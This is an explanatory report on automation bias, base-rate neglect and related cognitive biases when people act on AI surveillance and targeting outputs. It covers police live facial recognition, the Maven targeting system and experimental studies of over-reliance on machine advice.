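# Automation Bias and Other Cognitive Biases in Decisions Based on AI Surveillance and Targeting

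## How AI threat outputs reach a human decision, and what an alert is worth

Police forces, intelligence agencies and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search camera footage, satellite images, intercepted messages and records for signs of a threat. The software marks a face, a vehicle or a building, and a person usually decides whether to stop the passer-by, search the vehicle or strike the building. Software that ranks, flags or recommends while a person formally decides is called a decision-support system. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that the common belief that this person safeguards against the machine's mistakes creates a false sense of security, because the person may go along with the machine.

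Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, more than the machine's accuracy warrants, instead of checking other evidence. Confirmation bias means seeking, weighing or interpreting evidence so that it supports what one already believes. An analyst who expects a missile launcher at the edge of a wood, for example, will readily accept a label identifying one there. Optimism bias means underestimating the chance that one's own plan, system or safeguard will fail, and it affects the officials who buy a system as well as the people who operate it. Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting machine advice that is at least as good as the alternative.

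The harm these biases cause depends on what output the human decision-maker receives and how often it is right.

### From a camera to an arrest

Live facial recognition is the simplest case. British Transport Police, which polices Great Britain's railways, tried it at London stations in 2026. Officers first draw up a watchlist of people wanted by the police or courts, or under court orders with conditions. Cameras film a marked zone, and the software turns each face into a set of measurements, compares it with the watchlist images and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score reaches a threshold set by the force, the system generates an alert. Otherwise, nobody sees anything and the system deletes the face data. After an alert, an officer makes a visual comparison and decides whether to speak to the person.

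The Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.64 at every live facial recognition deployment from January to August 2026, according to its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The threshold is a point on the algorithm's own similarity scale, so an officer would be wrong to read it as a 64% chance that the two faces belong to the same person.

A facial recognition alert can identify someone correctly and still give officers no reason to detain him. The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes two alerts at Victoria in central London. Officers questioned one man briefly and let him go, because he was on the watchlist for court-imposed restrictions and there was no warrant for his arrest. About half an hour later they stopped and handcuffed another man. The force's record for Monday 11 May, whose arrest totals match the newspaper's,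 shows about 21,500 faces at that site and three alerts, all correct matches, which led to one arrest.

### From a satellite to a strike

Military targeting involves more steps. Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* lists six in the US "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The US military now carries out much of that chain in one piece of software, the Maven Smart System.

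Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a US data-integration company, replaced it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) calls Maven an AI-based decision-support system. It combines feeds that analysts used to consult on separate terminals, or even on paper, into a single map. The US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery for military objects and put a yellow box around each candidate. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). Another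 component proposes which weapon to send against which target. The user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the effect without leaving the program. Analysts can also question the data in plain language through large language models (Anthropic's Claude when CSIS wrote).

The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, by a US Army targeting officer, describes the human steps in using a Maven tool that searches large areas of imagery. After a satellite passes over, an algorithm processes the picture, and the detections appear at once on the screens of the imagery analysts and the artillery intelligence officer. Analysts accept or reject them. The staff then vet the remaining detections against three documents the commander has already approved: a list of the most valuable targets, standards for how certain and precise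 a target location must be, and guidance on how to attack each type of target. Targets that pass go into a prioritised list, and from there to the system that directs the guns.

The analysts' verdicts also go back to the developers, who use them to improve the models. This is sensible as long as the verdicts are good. If a tired analyst accepts a lorry as a launcher, the mistake moves on towards a decision to fire and also enters the training data as a correct detection.

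The US military uses Maven to speed up targeting. Probasco reports that about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The army says it wants to make 1,000 decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people split those decisions evenly and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Another official said at the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

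CSIS says the system speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its figures cover staff, targets and time, not error rates. Rosen and Anderson-Samways disagree, arguing in *AI Decision Support Systems* that people under time pressure find such recommendations hard to verify independently, but they don't give an error rate either. A count of strikes can't settle the disagreement unless we also know how many detections the analysts rejected and how many of the accepted ones later proved wrong.

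### Decision support and weapons that engage by themselves

With decision-support systems such as Maven, a person makes a decision about each target, but some weapons can choose and attack targets on their own. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that the US air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis have had an automatic mode since the 1980s. Once operators activate it, the systems engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. Someone judges that the situation calls for this mode before any particular target exists, and after that can at most interrupt it.

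The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, follows this line. By Rosen and Anderson-Samways's reading, it covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that only recommend. In practice, the gap between the two can be narrow. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how Maven automatically passes target data and fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved. Before that approval, software has already found the object, labelled it, ranked it and matched it to a weapon. The approval is an independent check only if the person giving it has looked at something besides the recommendation.

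### Four outcomes, and which of them count as bias

Advice can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or reject it. For a face alert in the street that makes four cases:

| | Officer follows the alert | Officer rejects the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert is right** | Officers stop a wanted person | A wanted person walks on |
| **Alert is wrong** | Officers stop a stranger | A stranger walks on |

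The absence of an alert also acts as advice. If the system fails to flag a passing wanted person, and the officer on the street has stopped checking faces because the system scans them, the officer makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

An outcome alone doesn't show automation bias in the bottom-left cell or algorithm aversion in the top-right one. Following a wrong alert is a commission error only if evidence against the alert was available and the person acted anyway. An officer who stops a stranger who looks strikingly like a fugitive, and has nothing else to go on, may have judged quite well. An analyst who rejects a correct detection because a more recent photograph shows an empty field has made a reasonable mistake. Bias is a pattern of following the system more or less often than its accuracy in cases of that kind justifies. The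 ideal is calibrated reliance, which means following it as often as that accuracy justifies.

Sometimes it is better to leave the machine alone. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers, whom the navy tells to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and manual corrections make crashes more likely. At other times it is better to investigate further. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship, and nearly caused an international incident, after an AI system using intercepted signals and open sources wrongly led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

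### How often an alert is right

Calibrated reliance needs a number to aim at, and the useful one is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that point to a real threat. It depends on three quantities:

- *b*, the base rate: the share of real threats among all the cases screened
- *s*, the share of real threats that the system flags
- *f*, the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake

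The formula divides correct alerts by all alerts:

positive predictive value = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a system screens one million people, of whom 100 are real threats, and flags 99% of the threats and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 threats and about 1,000 harmless people, so only about 9% of its alerts will be correct.

Most alerts are false even though the software is working properly. Harmless people outnumber threats by ten thousand to one, so even a tiny error rate among harmless people produces more alerts than the threats can. With 10,000 real threats in the million, about 91% of the same system's alerts would be correct, compared with about one in a thousand if there were a single threat.

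Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the alert is used for. It is very good as a reason to take a second look, since it narrows a million people down to about 1,100 and misses only one threat. But it would be monstrous to launch a missile on that basis, because about 91% of the people flagged are not threats.

### What a reviewer adds

If a person reviews each alert before anyone acts on it, and passes 95% of the true alerts and rejects 80% of the false ones, about 94 true alerts and 200 false ones get through. The share of alerts that are true rises to about 32%, but five more real threats are missed because the reviewer rejects correct alerts.

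A reviewer who relies heavily on the machine might also pass 95% of the true alerts but reject only 20% of the false ones. This reviewer would send forward 94 true alerts and 800 false ones, so about 10.5% would be right, barely better than the machine alone. On paper, this arrangement is identical to the previous one, with a human approving every action in both.

The difference is so large because the two reviewers change the odds that an alert is right by very different amounts. Before review, those odds are 99 to about 1,000. Review multiplies them by the share of true alerts the reviewer passes, divided by the share of false alerts the reviewer passes. The careful reviewer multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, and the one who leans on the machine multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. A reviewer who approved every alert would leave the odds unchanged.

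Using the 80% figure also assumes that it holds for the false alerts the machine actually produces. A face-matching system that wrongly flags 1,000 people in a million has picked out roughly the 1,000 who look most like someone on the watchlist, so the strangers a reviewer has to rule out are lookalikes. A test in which officers compare randomly paired faces will therefore overstate how many errors they catch on duty.

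Suppose half of the 1,000 false alerts are close lookalikes, of which the reviewer rejects only 20%, and the other half come from glare or blur, of which the reviewer rejects 80%. Then 400 lookalikes and 100 alerts from glare or blur get through, and the share of passed alerts that are correct drops from 32% to about 16%.

| Who checks the alerts | True alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | Share right |
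|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Reviewer who rejects 80% of false alerts | 94 | 200 | 32% |
| The same reviewer, half the false alerts being lookalikes | 94 | 500 | 16% |
| Reviewer who rejects 20% of false alerts | 94 | 800 | 10.5% |

Checking an alert against a different kind of evidence helps more than having a second reviewer look at the same picture. A police officer checking a face match can ask the man his name, and his answer doesn't depend on what he looks like. An analyst looking at a satellite image of a lorry has to find a separate source, such as an intercepted signal or a photograph from another day. That is harder when the software has already merged the sources. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect automation bias to be worst where a system combines several analytical steps into one recommendation. Their hypothetical example is a system that gives analysts a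 ranked target list with a confidence level for each entry.

### Moving the threshold

Operators can raise the share of correct alerts without any reviewer by raising the threshold, so that only closer matches trigger an alert. They pay for it in misses. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. The middle row below is the system from the example above, and the other two show, with invented but plausible rates, what might happen to it at a different setting:

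| Threshold | Threats flagged | Threats missed | False alerts | Share of alerts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| As in the example | 99 | 1 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Lower | 99.9 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1% |

No setting eliminates both false alerts and missed threats. Only a better algorithm or better images can do that, and until then someone has to decide how many false alerts to accept to avoid one missed threat. British Transport Police say they follow independent tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which recommended a setting that keeps false alerts and unequal effects on different groups to a minimum. That choice is defensible for a system that sends officers to confront people on a station concourse. A crew defending a ship against missiles would probably accept more false alerts to avoid missing a real attack.

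False alerts are easier to see than misses. Police log each false alert in the deployment record, and it may anger a member of the public. When a wanted man scores just below the threshold of 0.64, nothing is recorded, and the Metropolitan Police's table has no column for such misses. Forces can estimate them only by adding people to the watchlist, sending them past the cameras and counting how many the system finds.

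A ranked list also has a threshold, the point where staff stop reading, though it may not be written down. When commanders want more targets, they go further down the list, where the scores are weaker, and the share of correct entries falls as it would if an engineer had lowered a set threshold. This matters for the Israeli system Lavender, discussed in the section on target lists.

### Base-rate neglect

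People who learn that a system catches 99% of threats tend to conclude that an alert from it is 99% certain to be right. This mistake, called base-rate neglect, is judging how likely an alert is to be right from the system's accuracy alone and ignoring how rare the threat is. In the worked example, the correct figure is 9%. A low false alarm rate can lead to the same mistake. If only one harmless person in a thousand sets off the system, people may think that only one alert in a thousand is wrong, when in fact about 910 are.

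Accurate official figures can make an alert seem more reliable than it is. On 9 January 2026, the Metropolitan Police's cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned 7,720 faces and produced nine alerts, one of them false. The force's table gives the false alert rate as 0.01%, because it divides false alerts by the number of faces scanned. An officer looking at an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which was 11% that day.

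Over a longer period, the force's record is much better than the worked example. In 21 deployments in January 2026, it scanned about 307,000 faces and received 200 alerts. It classed two as false, so 99% were right. This is better than in the example because the false alarm rate was around 150 times lower than the 0.1% assumed there, and wanted people were more common, with at least one in every 1,550 faces rather than one in 10,000. Officers took no action after 65 of the 200 alerts, which again shows that a correct match is not always a reason to act.

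The 0.1% false alert rate was the target for a trial of facial recognition at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. That trial scanned only about 7,500 faces and produced no false alerts. If the London cameras had run at 0.1% in January, they would have produced about 307 false alerts alongside the 198 true ones, and fewer than 40% of all alerts would have been correct.

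Two other police trials, both using NEC's NeoFace M40 algorithm, show the effect of the base rate. The Western Australia figures come from Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results*, and the London station figures come from its *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Alerts that were right |
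|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, January 2026 | 307,000 | 200 | 2 | 0.00065% | 99% |
| Western Australia, five months | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 97% |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | at most 0.0002% | 0 of 1 |

Of the three, the railway trial had the lowest rate of false matches per face scanned but the highest share of false alerts. A single alert is far too few for a meaningful percentage, and nobody can tell from these counts whether the trial also missed people. But the most likely explanation is that hardly anyone on the list walked past. The force says in EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout* that it deliberately set a high bar for the offenders it was looking for. A shorter list of rarer people means a lower base rate, so even one false match in half a million faces can make every alert wrong.

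An officer who had spent January on the streets of Croydon would have good reason to trust an alert. If the same officer moved to the concourse at Euston station, that trust would be misplaced, even if the software performed exactly as before.

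## How automation bias replaces checking

An officer who has received only correct alerts for a month learns to look less closely at each one, and keeps the habit at the next station. Psychologists have studied how this happens since the early 1990s, mostly with pilots, doctors and students. The process starts with a cue, such as an alert, a label, a recommendation or a screen that shows no alert. The cue seems to settle the question the person was about to look into, so they consult fewer other sources, or none, and then act as if they had checked. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) builds on a 1998 definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who called the cue a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut.

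Because the machine is usually right, accepting its output without checking usually works, and each success gives the person less reason to check next time. After testing Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016, Jon McNeill, then the company's president, wrote in an email, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits" (quoted in Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). He had been busy with emails and calls. Within weeks another driver, who was watching a film, died when Autopilot failed to tell a white trailer from a bright sky.

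Trust learned this way can spread to other systems. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes work by Duan and colleagues in which people transferred trust from one AI system to another, though they rarely do so from one colleague to another. The review also describes an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

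### Two errors and one cause

Skipping the search produces a commission error when the cue is a wrong instruction and an omission error when the cue is silence. As an example of an omission error, Jovchevski and colleagues describe a pilot on autopilot who doesn't notice the aircraft drifting off its altitude because no warning sounds, even though the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan. For commission errors, they cite a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist displayed an instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using it shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

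A ranked list can cause both false matches and missed ones. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) note in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* that fingerprint examiners who work from a computer's ranked list of candidates declare more false matches near the top and overlook more true ones further down.

Romeo and Conti use "automation bias" and "automation complacency" interchangeably, but it is useful to distinguish them. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. For example, a guard who used to check the camera feed every minute now checks it every ten. This does no harm until the system fails. Automation bias concerns the decision, and a person can show it the first time they use a system, based only on the system's reputation.

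Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, trace both complacency and automation bias to attention. People have limited attention and shift it away from whatever seems under control. As long as nothing goes wrong, operators get no sign that they are monitoring too little, so the habit strengthens. An operator may also look straight at a gauge that contradicts the automation without taking in what it means, so a record of where someone looked can't prove that the person checked.

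### The flight-simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to do.

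Across 100 events, the aid failed to alert participants six times and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters told participants that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Everything was on the same screen, so participants could check the aid at a glance.

| Events | With the aid: correct responses | Without the aid: correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
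| 6 on which the aid stayed silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same events. They also obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, with accurate instruments in front of them. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one person obeyed none. (Skitka doesn't list the unaided students' score on those last six events. It is what remains after subtracting the other scores from their total.)

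Even so, people did better overall with the aid. They gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed, a net gain of five. If those rates held for a less reliable aid, it would have to fail on about one event in five before people did better without it, though they would presumably watch such an aid more closely.

The students added little to the aid's performance, although each was nominally supervising the flight and had perfect instruments. They scored 88.7, while someone who simply obeyed the aid, and did nothing when it was silent, would have scored 88.

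Participants underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so blind faith in it doesn't explain their errors. Their sense of responsibility for the gauges and map mattered more. The more strongly they agreed that the aid let them offload that responsibility, the more errors they made, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But they answered those questions after the flights, and a correlation can't show whether the attitude or the errors came first.

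### Not looking, and looking but following anyway

The students who obeyed the wrong instructions may never have checked the gauges, or may have checked them but believed the aid. Skitka tried to tell these explanations apart with written scenarios in which the contrary evidence was impossible to miss. In one, 70 students imagined an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They made 18 choices, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Similar scenarios with a car and a nuclear reactor gave −0.01 and 0.04.

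Skitka concludes that commission errors come mainly from failing to check other information. That fits the data, but the students were answering a questionnaire, without operating the system or having any history with it, so the scenarios show what people do when the information has already been gathered for them. In the car and reactor scenarios, people also leaned towards whichever source called for action. With the reactor, the average was 0.36 (towards the computer) when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 (towards the gauges) when the gauges did. A threat alert nearly always calls for action, so some of the obedience that experimenters attribute to automation may be a preference for acting.

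Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias in the same way, into weak and strong forms. In the weak form, which they call a kind of negligence, people follow the machine's cue without checking easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, people have the contrary evidence in mind and follow the cue anyway. The paper calls this a kind of deference, in which a person treats the machine's judgement as more authoritative than their own simply because it is the machine's.

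In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong computer advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

An example of the strong form of automation bias comes from Rosbach and colleagues (2025), who asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own answer with the AI's. Of those changes, 29 improved the estimate and 38 made a correct estimate wrong.

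Either form counts as bias only if the evidence was available, and Jovchevski and colleagues argue that evidence isn't available if workload or poor design puts it out of practical reach. If a schedule allows 72 seconds per target and opening a second source takes five minutes, an analyst who doesn't open it isn't negligent, and the fault lies with whoever set the schedule.

### What strengthens or weakens the effect

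People monitor a machine less carefully when its reliability is constant than when it varies. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges. They caught only about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four in five when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Buyers want a surveillance system that performs consistently for months, but such a system gives its operator few reminders to check it.

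In a second experiment by the same researchers, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, so complacency in monitoring seems to occur only when people have a competing task. But according to Jovchevski and colleagues, a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in decisions even when people had a single task, such as reading scans for cancer or interpreting heart traces. Removing an analyst's other duties would probably improve vigilance, but wouldn't stop a confident label from swaying the analyst's reading of an image.

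The evidence that time pressure worsens automation bias is mixed. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make experts abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, their estimates were further off. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people leaned more towards the AI's answer when they had less time to decide after seeing it, while more time with the material beforehand led them to trust their own view. The effect also depended on the task, since people resisted the AI more on spatial reasoning. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, likewise concludes that the effect of time pressure may vary with the task.

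Difficulty of checking has a clearer effect. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the harder it is to verify a machine's output, the more undue trust people place in it. Skitka's results suggest that even a little difficulty is enough. People showed no preference for the computer when both readings were spelled out on paper, but they followed 65% of wrong instructions when checking meant glancing across the screen during a busy task. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so the glance can't account for the whole gap. Still, checking is far harder for an analyst who has to request another satellite pass.

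Experience only partly protects people from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, all the radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly. When they were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced readers and 45.5% among the most experienced.

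Bond and colleagues found a similar pattern when 30 doctors read heart traces, according to Romeo and Conti. A wrong automated diagnosis cut accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology trainees and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors.

Experience helped Dratsch's radiologists resist commission errors, but omission errors were about equally common at every experience level. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones. Experience may help less with omissions because an expert can recognize that a label is wrong, but nothing prompts them to check when the system gives no alert. Matzen and colleagues, also in Romeo and Conti's review, found that people had more trouble noticing targets an AI had missed than noticing its false alarms.

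### False alarms and rare targets

When a machine keeps raising false alarms, people rely on it less. They answer its alarms more slowly or stop answering them, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most people roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true.

Matching, or investigating alerts only as often as they are correct, can be a very bad policy, even though it sounds like calibration. In the earlier example of a million people screened, about 9% of alerts were correct. An officer who investigated a random 9% of alerts would find about nine of the 99 flagged threats and miss the other 90. If a second look takes little effort, the officer should check every alert.

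Frequent false alarms don't always have this effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or reacted late. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning sounded, because they could follow the traffic themselves. A guard who hears an alarm about a place no camera covers can't see what is happening there and must guess from how often the alarm has been right before.

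People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, even without automation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among cluttered pictures of objects, a laboratory imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues traced most of the change to people demanding more evidence before saying "yes"; their ability to tell a target from clutter stayed about the same. The researchers also found the effect in newly trained airport screeners.

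In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analyzed millions of bag searches from the smartphone game *Airport Scanner* and found that detection rates fell steeply as items became rarer. Players have less at stake than airport staff, but studying items that almost never appear requires a data set of that size.

Screening software changes how rare threats are among the people a reviewer checks. In the worked example, one person in 10,000 is a threat before screening. Among those the software flags, about one in 11 is, so a reviewer sees real threats fairly often. Only one of the 998,901 people it doesn't flag is a threat. Judging by the baggage evidence, someone asked to watch the unflagged faces as a safeguard will almost certainly miss that person, even if they don't trust the software at all.

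### When following the machine is rational

People can be right to follow good advice against their own judgement. Suppose an analyst working alone correctly identifies vehicles as military or civilian 70% of the time, software does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, they will disagree on 34, and the software will be right in 27 of those and the analyst in seven. If the analyst knows only these averages, the best policy is to accept the software's answer every time they disagree.

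But under that policy, the analyst abandons a correct judgement in seven cases out of 100. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a common measure of automation bias, proposed by Goddard and colleagues in 2012, which counts the cases where wrong advice overturns a correct first answer. By that measure, the analyst has an automation bias rate of 7%, the same as the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment (38 out of 560).

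The analyst corrects 27 mistakes and spoils seven correct answers, while the pathologists corrected 29 mistakes and spoiled 38 correct answers. On those numbers, changing their minds did the pathologists no good overall, which is hard to defend as sensible deference. The evidence is weak, though, because a split of 29 to 38 could easily arise by chance.

Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that such experts were unsure of themselves and reasonably trusted a system with a good record. They reply that trust is well placed only if it matches what the system can do, however confident the user is. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't sure. An AI system rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people with irregular incomes, but defers to it anyway because it is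 usually accurate. His uncertainty doesn't excuse him, because he knew the system was weak in cases like this.

The example works, but the analyst's confidence still matters. Suppose the vehicle analyst is right 95% of the time when he feels certain, and the software is still right 90% of the time in those cases. When they disagree, the software is right only about a third of the time, so he should overrule it. Confidence that tracks accuracy is evidence about the case at hand, and researchers who don't record it can't distinguish a reasonable change of mind from a biased one.

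To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to know how accurate people are on the same cases without help, how accurate the machine is on such cases, and what participants knew about both. Participants should give an answer and a confidence rating before they see the advice, and the experimenter should record which other evidence they opened. Some participants should receive identical advice from a person, because people also follow wrong advice from each other.

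Pearson and colleagues compared responses to AI and human guidance. They asked 295 people to say whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that supposedly came from an AI or from humans and was wrong half the time. The AI-guidance group agreed with wrong guidance on an average of 17.9 of 40 faces, compared with 16.7 for the human-guidance group. The difference in overall agreement was not statistically significant.

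People without guidance get about 67% of such faces right, so people who ignored the guidance would still agree with it on about 13 of 40 faces when it was wrong and about 27 of 40 when it was right. The AI group agreed on 17.9 and 30.5, so the guidance added about four or five agreements when it was wrong and about four when it was right. Pearson and colleagues infer that participants used guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful. But the gap between agreement with right and wrong guidance is no wider than it would have been if everyone had ignored the guidance, so it shows only that people could often judge the faces for themselves.

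Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) did find that AI advice had more influence than human advice, in a game where players saw a stranger's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with them. Among players who thought the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did when an AI recommended it. The same recommendation from a human expert had no significant effect. Jovchevski and colleagues treat this as good evidence of strong automation bias. It is better evidence than the pathology study, because the players had recorded their own view and only the label on the advice differed. However, the players had no record of the AI's accuracy, so the experiment shows that they deferred more to advice labelled "AI" but not how much they should have deferred.

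### How firm the evidence is

Recent reviews agree that automation bias is real but differ on how large it is outside the laboratory. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that its size and persistence vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 studies with 19,774 participants, but only five of the studies concerned national security. Some found no automation bias and pointed to confirmation bias instead. Measurement is part of the problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares the competing definitions and metrics researchers use.

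The most serious doubt about the evidence for automation bias is that much of the effect may come from participants who had no reason to check, as *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests. The survey counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, and all four studies that found no automation bias were of this kind.

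That can't be the whole explanation, because Dratsch's radiologists and Bond's doctors were doing work they knew, and wrong advice cut their accuracy by nearly half or more. Those studies have a different weakness, which is their high error rate. The advice was wrong in 12 of the 40 cases the radiologists read after the first ten, and in half the cases where Bond's doctors saw a single diagnosis. In the Metropolitan Police's January deployments, two of 200 alerts were false. If people check less when a system is usually right, officers may catch false alerts even less often than these experiments suggest. An experiment at the police's error rate would have to show each participant about 1,000 alerts to include ten false ones.

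## Whether soldiers over-trust or distrust AI advice

Soldiers may behave differently from the doctors, pilots and students in most research on automation bias, because they train for decisions about force and trusting AI too much or too little can kill. Six recent experiments on this question had conflicting results. Members of the public and West Point cadets sometimes abandoned a right answer because an AI gave a different one. Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when an AI supplied the intelligence, and trainee officers in Australia made much the same decisions with or without AI labels.

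### When an AI contradicts a first answer

The largest of these experiments tested civilians on a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice images with feedback, each person completed ten rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds in each to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, a supposed team member then gave its own identification, and the participant could keep or change the first answer.

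The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this team member as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing, and they randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often for a human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in testing. People who got every practice image wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

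The "curve" of the title relates switching to an index of people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. With other factors held constant, people at the bottom of the index switched in 20% of rounds with AI advice. The rate rose to 25% further up the index and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On their account, complete novices are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts rely on it about as much as they should.

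The switching rates alone can't support that account. The experts switched least, so by this measure they were more averse to AI than the novices. Whether a switch was good also depended on whether the advice was right, which it was only half the time. The share of switches that improved the answer is a better sign of calibration. Among people who did badly during practice, that share was about half at the lowest levels of AI background and nearly 70% at the highest.

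The top of the curve is also based on few participants. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

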